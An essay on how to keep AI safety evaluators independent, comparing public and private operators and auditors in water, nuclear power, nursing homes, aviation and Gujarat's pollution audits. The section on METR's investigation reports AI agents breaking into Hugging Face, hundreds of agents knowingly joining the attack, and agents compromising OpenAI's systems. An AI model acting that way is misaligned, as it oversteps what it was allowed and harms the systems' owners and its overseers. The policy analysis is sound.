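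Public operators did worse on all four measures, but the absolute differences are small. A public utility commits 0.02 more health violations a year than a similar private utility, or one more every 50 years. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility that reports under the Clean Air Act, the difference between public and private facilities was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the great variety of facilities.

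Public power plants and hospitals that broke the air law were also about 20% less likely to be fined than private ones. They were 1% less likely to receive any sanction, and public water utilities were 3% less likely to face formal action, but neither difference was statistically significant.

These results are evidence against the weak public-good assumption, at least for written rules, because public operators did slightly worse than private ones doing the same work. They give even less support to the idea that ownership largely determines safety. A power plant or hospital that broke the air rules one year was about 52 percentage points more likely to break them the next, so the persistent differences between individual operators were much larger than the one-point gap between public and private ones.

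The results do not show that public managers care less about people's health. The proposed explanation is that public bodies have difficulty raising money, and they may also do harder work because they often have to serve places that firms avoid. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warned against treating the findings as a simple case for privatisation, which can reduce accountability. He suggested that stronger incentives and more help for public bodies might also work.

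### Violations that nobody measures

Water systems take most of their own samples and report the results, so an operator that skips a test may never have to report contamination. Fu, Liu and Swallow, in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, examined this problem with records from 317,587 American water systems between 1988 and 2017. They separated health violations, such as too much arsenic or faulty treatment, from failures to monitor water or report results.

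Public systems had more health violations but fewer monitoring and reporting violations. Many systems in the data belong to places like campsites and restaurants, so Fu and colleagues repeated the analysis for community systems, which supply the same people all year. A public community system had about one more health violation every 100 years than a private one, and one fewer monitoring violation every ten years.

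Fu and colleagues suspect that some private operators skip a sample when they know something is wrong. If an operator misses a sample, the state may do no more than ask for it. But if the sample shows contamination, the operator may have to hire engineers or replace pipes, and for the most urgent health threats it must warn customers within 24 hours. Many private systems that missed a sample never submitted it later, which gives the suspicion some support. However, Fu and colleagues did not observe anyone's intentions, and they do not conclude that public water is less safe.

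Fu and colleagues' finding on monitoring seems to contradict Konisky and Teodoro, who found more monitoring violations in public utilities. System size may explain much of the discrepancy. Konisky and Teodoro left out systems serving fewer than 10,000 people, whereas most of the systems Fu and colleagues studied are much smaller. Among community systems serving more than 50,000 people, Fu and colleagues' estimates imply that public ones had about 0.18 more monitoring violations a year than private ones, almost exactly the gap Konisky and Teodoro found. However, in the full sample, this reversal nearly disappears when the comparison is limited to systems in the same municipality.

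Location also accounts for much of the gap in health violations between public and private systems. The gap in the full sample shrank by about two-thirds once Fu and colleagues compared systems in the same municipality and year. Many public systems seem to have more violations partly because of where they are, for example in towns with polluted water or little money.

The same difficulty affects any count of AI safety failures. A developer that tests its models thoroughly will find more dangerous behaviour than one that tests them carelessly, so if both publish their findings, the careful developer may look worse. A fair comparison would also have to record how much testing each did.

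### Nuclear reactors sold to competitive generators

Starting in the late 1990s, American electricity companies sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent producers. The old owners had charged regulated prices based on their costs, while the new ones sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety for profit.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety had, if anything, improved at nuclear reactors after they were sold. Hausman compared the change at these reactors with the change at reactors that weren't sold, which separates the effect of the sales from national trends. Fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure and "initiating events" (unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction) all fell at the sold reactors, though the estimates were imprecise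 because such events are rare. Earlier research that Hausman cites found that electricity generation at the sold reactors rose by about 10 percentage points.

Her explanation is that the new owners lost more money when a reactor stopped. A running reactor earned large profits in a competitive market, and a safety problem could shut it down for months. A shutdown worried the old owners less because their regulated prices covered their costs. Dubin and Rothwell had argued in 1987 that such pricing rules affect how much a company gains from avoiding accidents.

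But the improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the data on initiating events and found that the effect became much smaller and less significant after they corrected what they considered errors in the methods and data. It was not statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008, or when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their results don't show that the sales made reactors more dangerous, so the policymakers' fear of profit-seeking owners still lacks support.

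*Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) mainly compares two ways of paying private owners, not public and private ownership, because the reactors' sellers were mostly private too. It defines these sales as transfers from regulated, investor-owned utilities to independent producers that had a profit motive to increase output. The owners with more to gain from running their reactors had a safety record at least as good as the others'. This is evidence for the design claim, but it isn't conclusive because the sales also brought in new managers, who may simply have been better at the job.

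The American experience may not apply elsewhere. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, studied how restructuring electricity industries affected reactor reliability, which is related to safety but not the same. The effects varied widely between countries, and in much of the world reliability improved only modestly or not at all.

### Nursing homes bought by private equity

A study of American nursing homes was much less favorable to private owners. Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell, Constantine Yannelis and Abhinav Gupta examined homes owned by private equity firms, which buy businesses, often with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), they estimated that going to such a home raised a short-stay patient's risk of dying by about 11%.

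Simply comparing death rates would have been misleading, because homes owned by private equity tended to admit healthier patients. Gupta and colleagues instead used the fact that people usually choose a nursing home near where they live. Whether the nearest home belongs to a private equity firm has little to do with how ill a person is, so it works somewhat like a lottery. The private equity homes also had fewer nurses per patient and complied less well with care standards, which helps to explain the deaths.

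This is close to what Hart and colleagues would predict. Frail patients can't easily judge their care or move elsewhere, and the government pays for much of that care but can't specify every detail of it. An owner who employs fewer nurses keeps the savings, while the patients bear most of the harm. Private equity firms have an especially strong reason to cut costs if they have debts to repay and plan to sell soon.

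But most American nursing homes were run for profit before private equity arrived. Gupta and colleagues, like Hausman, mainly compared one kind of private owner with another, and did not test whether public homes would have been safer. Their study shows that private owners do not always protect their customers, and how much private owners can differ. Reactor owners needed to avoid shutdowns to raise profits, which gave them a financial reason to operate safely, whereas nursing home owners could raise profits by employing fewer nurses.

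### Operators and overseers

Nearly all of these studies compare operators, such as power plants and nursing homes, which correspond to AI developers rather than to overseers like METR or UK AISI. A public body could run a risky plant badly because it can't raise money for repairs, and still be good at inspecting other people's plants.

Konisky and Teodoro's findings are therefore most relevant to proposals for governments to build frontier models themselves. They suggest that a public laboratory would need outside regulation at least as much as a private one, and that its regulator might be more lenient. They also apply to public institutes that run risky tests. UK AISI was acting as an operator when its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet, and a British regulator might have found it harder to punish the institute than a company that made the same mistake.

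Evidence about overseers is rarer, but Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025) found in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* that the American nuclear regulator disproportionately sends less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. They estimate that doubling an inspector's experience would raise the plant staff's scores in emergency training by only 0.3 percentage points, but would save the industry about $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue. All the inspectors work for the same public agency, so the difference comes from how the agency assigns its staff, not from who owns it. An AI institute could have the same problem if it assigned its best testers to the developers that are easiest to reach.

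### The regulator behind the results

The operators in these studies all worked under binding safety rules. The American nuclear regulator can shut down a reactor, and the EPA and the states can fine a power plant. Hausman stresses that her explanation depends on a strong regulator and that her results might not hold under less strict rules. Without the threat of a shutdown, the owner of a profitable reactor would have a reason to keep it running despite a fault.

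The EU can order a developer to withdraw a model, but in the United States testing before release is voluntary. An American AI developer may therefore have less to lose from a safety problem than the owner of a reactor. Hausman also warns that the incentive to operate safely may fail when a plant is about to close, because its owner no longer expects future profits and may skip repairs. An AI company running out of money could be in the same position.

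The studies also measure small failures, which are common enough to count. Hausman could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, so she assumed that plants with fewer fires and malfunctions were also less likely to have one. That is plausible, but the habits that prevent small accidents do not always prevent large ones. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, executives were visiting the rig partly to celebrate seven years without a serious injury to its workers.

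Counting the catastrophes themselves would not help much. Suppose one group of 50 reactors averages one catastrophe every 10,000 reactor-years, and a second group of 50 is twice as dangerous. Over 20 years, each group would run for 1,000 reactor-years, so the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.1 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. There is about a 74% chance that neither group would have any, and their records would then look equally good.

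This problem is worse for AI, which has a much shorter history than nuclear power and whose systems change every few months. Researchers could count smaller failures, such as the breaches of 2026, but nobody yet knows how well these predict a disaster. A public or private developer might have few recorded incidents because it is safe, because it has been lucky, or because it often fails to notice them.

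### Applying the prison model to AI testing

The reasoning of Hart and colleagues applies to overseers better than the data do, because it covers any work that a contract can't fully describe. A government that hires a private firm to test models can't easily specify how hard the firm should look for unexpected dangers, so the firm's owners can save money by using less skilled testers.

A non-profit such as METR has a weaker incentive to save money because it has no owners to keep the savings, though it may still want to save in order to run more projects or survive a bad year.

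The model does not clearly support using public testers either. Hart and colleagues judged prisons suited to public ownership partly because they saw little scope for improving them. The science of testing AI is still immature, so better methods matter a great deal, and a public institute may give its staff little reward for developing them. In this respect AI testing looks more like schools, where the model was inconclusive because cost cuts could do great harm but innovation was also important.

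Hart and colleagues thought competition could solve the problem for schools, since parents would take their children away from a school that cut corners. They rejected letting convicts choose their prisons, because prisons would then compete by allowing drugs, gangs and perhaps easy escapes. An AI developer that chooses its own evaluator resembles the convict more than the parent, because it may prefer an evaluator that finds nothing wrong. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, has tested how much such arrangements matter.

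Hart and colleagues suggested that judges might choose which prisons to send inmates to, so that better prisons would receive more inmates and more money. But they noted that some judges might prefer harsh prisons and others lenient ones, and that prisons would then cater to the judges' tastes rather than to the public interest. The equivalent for AI would be a public body that assigns evaluators to developers. Evaluators could likewise learn to please the officials who assign them, so competition would improve AI testing only if those officials wanted careful tests and could recognise them.

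## Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the evaluator

A developer that can choose its own evaluator may prefer one that finds nothing wrong. A developer can also influence an evaluator it did not choose, for instance by withholding data, insisting on changes to the report or offering the report's author a better-paid job. A government can influence its own testing institute in similar ways. Independence therefore requires several conditions, and an evaluator may meet only some of them.

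### Six conditions of independence

| Condition | Question to ask | How a private evaluator can fail | How a public evaluator can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer hires the firm it expects to be lenient | A minister appoints a director who is close to the industry |
| Payment | Who pays, and can they withhold the money? | A harsh report costs the firm its next contract | A legislature cuts the budget after an unwelcome report |
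| Access | Who decides what the evaluator sees? | The developer hands over a selection of its records | The developer does the same, because the agency has no right to inspect |
| Publication | Who can change or stop the report? | A contract forbids the firm to disclose its findings | A superior orders the agency to keep its findings secret |
| Tenure | Who can end the work, and on what grounds? | The developer cancels the contract | A president dismisses the director |
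| Later employment | Where might the staff work next? | Testers hope for a job with the developer | Officials hope for the same job, at several times their salary |

CAISSI did not meet the criteria for publication and tenure in 2026, when officials halted its public reports and it lost two directors within a few months. METR did not meet the publication criterion in its first trials on GPT-4 and Claude.

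An evaluator funded by an industry is not always dependent on that industry. The US Food and Drug Administration gets close to half of its budget from fees paid by the companies it regulates. A drug company owes its fee whether or not the agency approves its drug, so it can't punish a refusal by paying less. A firm that pays an auditor directly, by contrast, can end the payments on its own. The industry as a whole has more influence over the agency than a single company does, because Congress renews the fees every few years after the agency has negotiated with companies.

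Rules on auditors' later employment are common in accounting. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. AI evaluators may need a similar rule, since frontier developers want people with the same skills and pay far more than governments or non-profits.

Some of the conditions conflict. An evaluator whom nobody can dismiss is safe from retaliation but can also neglect the work. One who spends years inside a developer will understand its systems better than a visitor, but will probably also make friends there. So the grounds for dismissing an evaluator matter, as well as who can do it.

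### The Gujarat audit experiment

Good evidence on selection and payment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants that could cause heavy pollution. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution, and report to the plant and to the public regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. In a two-year experiment with the Board, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether auditors would be more honest on different terms (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

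The old system had several formal safeguards. The Board certified every audit team and reconsidered the certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The Board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues inferred that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

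The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of the plants for a reformed system with four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to measure 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
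- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of these plants without telling the auditors, which showed how honest auditors were under the old system.

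Auditors reported that 93% of the plants in this sample met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors seem to have invented figures that were low enough to be legal but not so low that they looked suspicious. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings were false passes, in which the auditor reported a legal level when the true level was illegal.

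The reform cut false passes by about 80%, but it didn't eliminate dishonesty. Auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm reported more pollution at plants it had been assigned than at plants that had hired it. Its owners, staff and profit motive were the same in both cases, so the terms of the work changed its honesty. This is some of the strongest evidence for the design claim.

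### Why the reform reduced pollution

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured the pollution from both groups of plants. Average levels were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. The improvement came entirely from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

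The regulator's use of penalties explains why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70% of cases. When pollution exceeded the limit by less than 50%, it did so in under 10% of cases. Only plants that the Board was likely to punish severely therefore had reason to fear an honest audit. If the Board had never punished anyone, accurate reports might have changed nothing.

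Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change helped. They also argue that each change depends on the others. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can simply keep the extra money. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency can still win business, which weakens the effect of checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little can't afford to take the measurements.

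Even a fairly low rate of checking can catch an auditor who lies repeatedly. Suppose an auditor falsified reports at five plants, and each plant had an independent 20% chance of being measured again by the engineers. The chance that they would remeasure at least one of the five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues estimate the benefit of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the results might fade over time, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

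AI evaluations are harder to check than pollution measurements. Competent engineers who sample the same smoke should get similar numbers, but two competent evaluators might disagree about whether a model can help someone build a weapon because one of them thought of a better way to test it. If pay depended on agreement with a second evaluator, an evaluator who found something new could lose money. Re-checks would work better for simpler matters, such as whether the evaluator ran the tests it reported and whether the results can be repeated.

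Frequently reassigning AI evaluators would also be wasteful, because a new evaluator needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem in financial auditing, where an auditor has to learn a client's books, and suggested assigning auditors for more than one year.

### Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX

The regulator in Gujarat relied on outsiders whom the plants hired, whereas the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies partly on the manufacturer's own employees. The FAA has long let them approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check everything. From 2009 Boeing ran its own unit of these representatives. It chose them, paid them and managed their careers, although their legal duty was to represent the FAA.

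The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. MCAS contributed to crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 that killed 346 people. In 2020 the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot once took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, about four in ten of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

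The representatives lacked independence in selection, pay, tenure and later employment because Boeing controlled their jobs, and Boeing was in a hurry to compete with Airbus. The FAA was also at fault. It kept the final say over certification, but the committee found cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own engineers at Boeing's request. The FAA's authority therefore did not make up for the representatives' dependence on Boeing.

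In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Even an honest evaluator could be misled in this way if it depends on what a developer chooses to disclose.

Congress kept the system, but a 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each representative and lets it penalise supervisors who interfere with their work. Boeing still pays the representatives, so the law changed their selection and tenure more than the source of their pay.

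### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

Many people who study nuclear safety consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) a success, although on paper it looks even less independent than Boeing's unit. American nuclear companies founded it in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They pay for it, their chief executives sit on its board, and many of its inspectors are on loan from them. INPO does not publish its plant assessments.

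According to *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, every nuclear company believed after Three Mile Island that one more serious accident anywhere could destroy the whole industry. Each company therefore wanted the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to be strict with the others. INPO inspects and grades each plant about every two years, and chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare with everyone else's. The grades also affect what companies pay for insurance. A single company can't dismiss INPO the way a factory in Gujarat could replace its auditor.

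Peer pressure wasn't always enough to make plant owners improve. INPO's private inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner made few improvements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, had the power to make the company act, and in 1987 it shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board bluntly that its management had failed, and senior executives left.

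INPO's success is hard to measure. American reactors became more reliable after 1979, but the regulator also became stricter and companies gained experience. INPO's grades are confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with what happened later.

AI developers depend on each other's safety to some extent, because a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them. But an AI developer may gain a great deal by releasing a model first, whereas a nuclear company gained little from running its plant ahead of a distant rival's. There is also no American regulator that can shut down an AI developer for poor safety, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant.

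### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spend six days at the company investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail, so readers can judge it against most of the conditions.

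METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models because the records were far too long for three people to read. This made METR dependent on a model involved in the attack. Most of the analysis came from agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents had lied, but could not rule it out.

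OpenAI controlled METR's access to evidence but expanded it as the work went on. It first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out that the evidence was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually provided about 1,300 records. METR then randomly sampled 100 messages between agents and tried to find each sender in the records. It concluded that the records included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any evaluator that can't collect its own evidence could use a similar test to check whether the developer has left something out.

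The limits on scope were more serious. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI set the period covered as 26 June to 13 July. Those dates excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and the repairs it planned. The public therefore learned a lot about how the agents behaved but much less about whether OpenAI had been careless.

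OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general account of the scope and terms. For example, it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.

METR admits that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected its judgement while it drafted the report and negotiated redactions. It stands by its conclusions, and the report was not flattering, since it described hundreds of agents knowingly joining an attack. The admission still matters because METR had removed the most obvious source of bias by refusing payment. An evaluator that needs permission for its next investigation still has a reason to keep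 the developer happy, and so does a public institute with no right of access, such as UK AISI.

A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates air crashes, and thought legislation might be needed to make companies accept this after serious incidents. Shortly before its visit, METR had called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least to review companies' investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's agreement with METR fell short of such a review, because METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and was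 not supposed to check the report's claims.

### Commercial and embedded evaluators

Commercial testing firms usually depend on developers for income as well as access. The security company Irregular, for example, has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. There are so few frontier developers that losing one as a customer could severely hurt such a firm.

A small market may encourage honesty, because everyone knows the few firms in it and a scandal could ruin one of them. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but note that recent American history counts against relying on it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, three agencies dominated bond rating, and the sellers of the bonds paid them. The agencies still gave high ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed.

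Embedded evaluators could solve some of the problems METR had at OpenAI. An embedded evaluator is an outsider with standing access to a developer's models, staff and internal records. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An evaluator who is already inside when an incident happens doesn't have to wait for an invitation, and may notice problems the developer wouldn't have thought to show a visitor.

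An embedded evaluator shares an office with the people whose work it judges, as Boeing's representatives did. It would be better protected than they were if an outside organisation employed it, it had a fixed term that the developer could not cut short, and it could take serious concerns to a public authority without the developer's permission. A voluntary pledge is a weak guarantee of tenure, because the developer could honour it only until the evaluator finds a problem that would be expensive to address.

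### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for each of its six signatories to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to Mascellino, and the text leaves open the possibility that governments may eventually make the measures law. But Business Standard notes that the Accord provides no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

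CNA (2026) reports that the companies and the administration agreed in December on a deadline of 31 December 2026 for each company to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. A company may therefore have to choose its auditor a month before it has settled the minimum standards the auditor will check.

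The table compares the Accord with the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the work | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | The plant | The plant | The plant, or the regulator by striking off the auditor | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat after the reform | A lottery | A central fund | The regulator, but not the plant | The plant and the regulator |
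| Boeing's FAA representatives | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing or the FAA | Boeing and the FAA |
| INPO | The industry jointly | The industry jointly | The industry jointly | Mainly the companies' executives |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR, apart from free credits | OpenAI | The public, after OpenAI's redactions |
| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | The developer | A committee of the developer's board |

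The Accord is weaker on these points than the system that failed in Gujarat, where a public regulator at least certified the auditors and received their reports. Under the Accord, a company could hire a lenient firm and show the report only to its own board without breaking any of its commitments.

Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, similarly criticises the Accord for not defining who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A firm could help to design a developer's controls and then audit them, or could agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. She wants auditors to disclose their business with the developer, explain their methods and submit their work to independent review. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from rules that require accredited auditors, but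 the gap she describes is real.

Her remedies would do less about selection and payment. A highly qualified auditor who discloses every conflict could still know that the developer will choose someone else next year if it dislikes the report. The auditors in Gujarat also had to meet technical standards, including degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology.

A defender of the Accord could argue that auditors and staff will give the board franker advice if the report stays private. INPO keeps its assessments secret for the same reason. Directors also have good reason to want the truth about agents that might break into other people's computers, since another breach could bring lawsuits and new laws. But INPO's assessments reach rival companies and affect insurance costs, so a company with a bad grade has to explain itself to people outside its own boardroom. The Accord would come closer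 to this model if the six companies agreed to show their auditors' reports to one another or to an insurer.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed requiring each AI developer to buy the services of a licensed private regulator of its choice. Hadfield and Freedman later described a voluntary version of this scheme. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the regulators' customers.

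Hadfield and Freedman explain why developers might also submit to licensed verifiers voluntarily. Under a bill in Ohio, a court would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a licensed verifier had examined its model, though a victim could try to prove otherwise. Insurers might charge verified developers less, and governments and large companies might refuse to buy from unverified ones. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes this scheme.

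These rewards could persuade developers to accept verification, but they would also make a lenient verifier more valuable. If verification saved a developer $200 million in insurance and lawsuits, the developer could pay a lenient verifier far more than the tests cost. Licensing is supposed to prevent this, because the verifier could lose its licence and with it its whole business. But auditors in Gujarat also needed a licence, and false reporting was still routine because the regulator seldom had independent evidence of who was lying.

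Without staff who can repeat some of the verifiers' tests, a state would not know when a verifier has misled it or is using outdated methods. It would therefore need much of the expertise it hoped to get from the market. Lawsuits could do part of this checking. If a victim sues a verified developer, a court might order the release of the test records, which would expose careless work, but only after the harm.

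Competition among verifiers would do more good if it rewarded accuracy. A government could publish how often each verifier missed a weakness that other testers later found. Insurers lose money when a model they insure causes damage, so they would have reason to prefer the verifiers with the best records.

California's legislators have considered both licensing and registration. The 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have helped the developer defend itself in some lawsuits over injury or damage. The attorney general could have ended a body's designation if it lost its independence from the industry. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would only have required AI auditors to register with a state agency, which would have published information about them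 and taken reports of misconduct. A public register makes it easier to notice bad auditors, but developers would still choose and pay their auditors.

### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

The American proposal closest to the Gujarat reform comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that works on science policy. Its memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, recommends a new federal body to accredit auditors and assign them to audits, so no developer would pick its own auditor. Fees from participating companies would fund the system.

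Garcia and Siegel Singh favour private auditors under government supervision partly because they expect federal agencies to become less independent. They cite two Supreme Court cases. *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies' reading of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. But the clearinghouse they propose would also be a federal body. A president who could dismiss its head might push it to accredit friendly auditors or to assign the strictest one to a company he disliked.

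A lottery would limit this danger, because the head of the clearinghouse would have no say in which accredited auditor was assigned to which developer. The president would then have to interfere with accreditation, which affects every developer and is easier for outsiders to notice than a single assignment.

The fees are a bigger weakness because paying them would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad report could decline to take part. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory and the regulator could close a plant that didn't submit one, roughly 30% of plants failed to do so in each year of the experiment. Some of these plants had closed or claimed that the rule didn't apply to them, but Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants under the old system were also avoiding audits.

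A lottery to assign AI evaluators would also have few organisations to draw from. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, but only a handful of organisations in the world can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities in biology. If there were five, and two had recently worked for the developer, the clearinghouse would draw from three. Fees that covered the full cost of careful testing might attract more organisations, much as the fixed payment in Gujarat attracted more auditors than the experiment could use.

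Developers could fairly object that each new evaluator could leak their secrets. The risk is smaller if evaluators work on the developer's premises and leave the records there, as METR did at OpenAI. A developer could still use secrecy as an excuse to refuse, so the clearinghouse would need a legal right of access. In Europe the AI Office already has that right, so it could probably choose its independent experts by lot, and pay others to repeat part of their work, without a new law.

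## When the builder of AI is also its overseer

Assigning evaluators by lottery works only if the overseer and the builder are separate bodies. A body has a conflict of roles when it wants an AI system to exist and also judges whether the system is safe. It has a dual mandate when a law requires it to both promote and police an activity.

A company has this conflict whenever it relies on its own safety team. The team may care only about safety, but the executives who set its budget and decide what to do with its findings also have a model to sell. OpenAI's decision to resume training in October 2026 is an example. A state that ran its own AI project would have the same conflict, because its testers would answer to the president or minister who had promised to build the system. The conflict can arise even without a profit motive, whenever people's budgets, reputations or hopes for their country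 depend on finishing the system.

Combining the roles has some advantages, since the people who build a system usually know it best. Combining them is most dangerous when the evidence is unclear, because a body that wants to go ahead can treat every open safety question as one it will answer later.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission to continue making nuclear weapons, promote private nuclear power, and protect the public from the hazards of that power. The Commission kept this combined mandate for 20 years. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, Walker (2000) calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". Walker was the official historian of the agency that later took over the Commission's safety work.

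The Commission had no profits to make, and there was no urgent need for nuclear electricity. Officials hurried mainly because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead, and one commissioner, Thomas Murray, spoke of a "nuclear power race". Companies were more hesitant because they saw little chance of quick profits. General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant unless Congress provided accident insurance, which it did in the Price-Anderson Act. The public body therefore urged private firms to go faster than they wanted, although the firms were worried about their own losses as well as the public's.

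In January 1956, a group of electricity companies applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that too little was known to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June, while the Commission was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony.

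Murray told Congress about the panel's doubts the next day. The Commission then offered the report to Congress's atomic energy committee only on condition that it stayed confidential, and refused to give it to the governor of Michigan. In August the commissioners granted the construction permit by three votes to one, with Murray against.

Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the Commission would not ordinarily grant a permit in these circumstances, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program". The majority argued that the companies would still have to settle the safety questions before operating the reactor. However, a regulator will probably find it harder to reject a reactor that companies have already paid for than one that has not been built. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but nobody was hurt.

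Congress responded to the dispute by making the panel's reports public and requiring hearings on every reactor application. The Commission disliked these reforms but accepted them because they were attached to the insurance bill it wanted. Congressional staff also considered moving regulation to a separate agency but advised against it, mainly because they thought it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. AI institutes have similar trouble recruiting today.

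### Safety findings that threatened the programme

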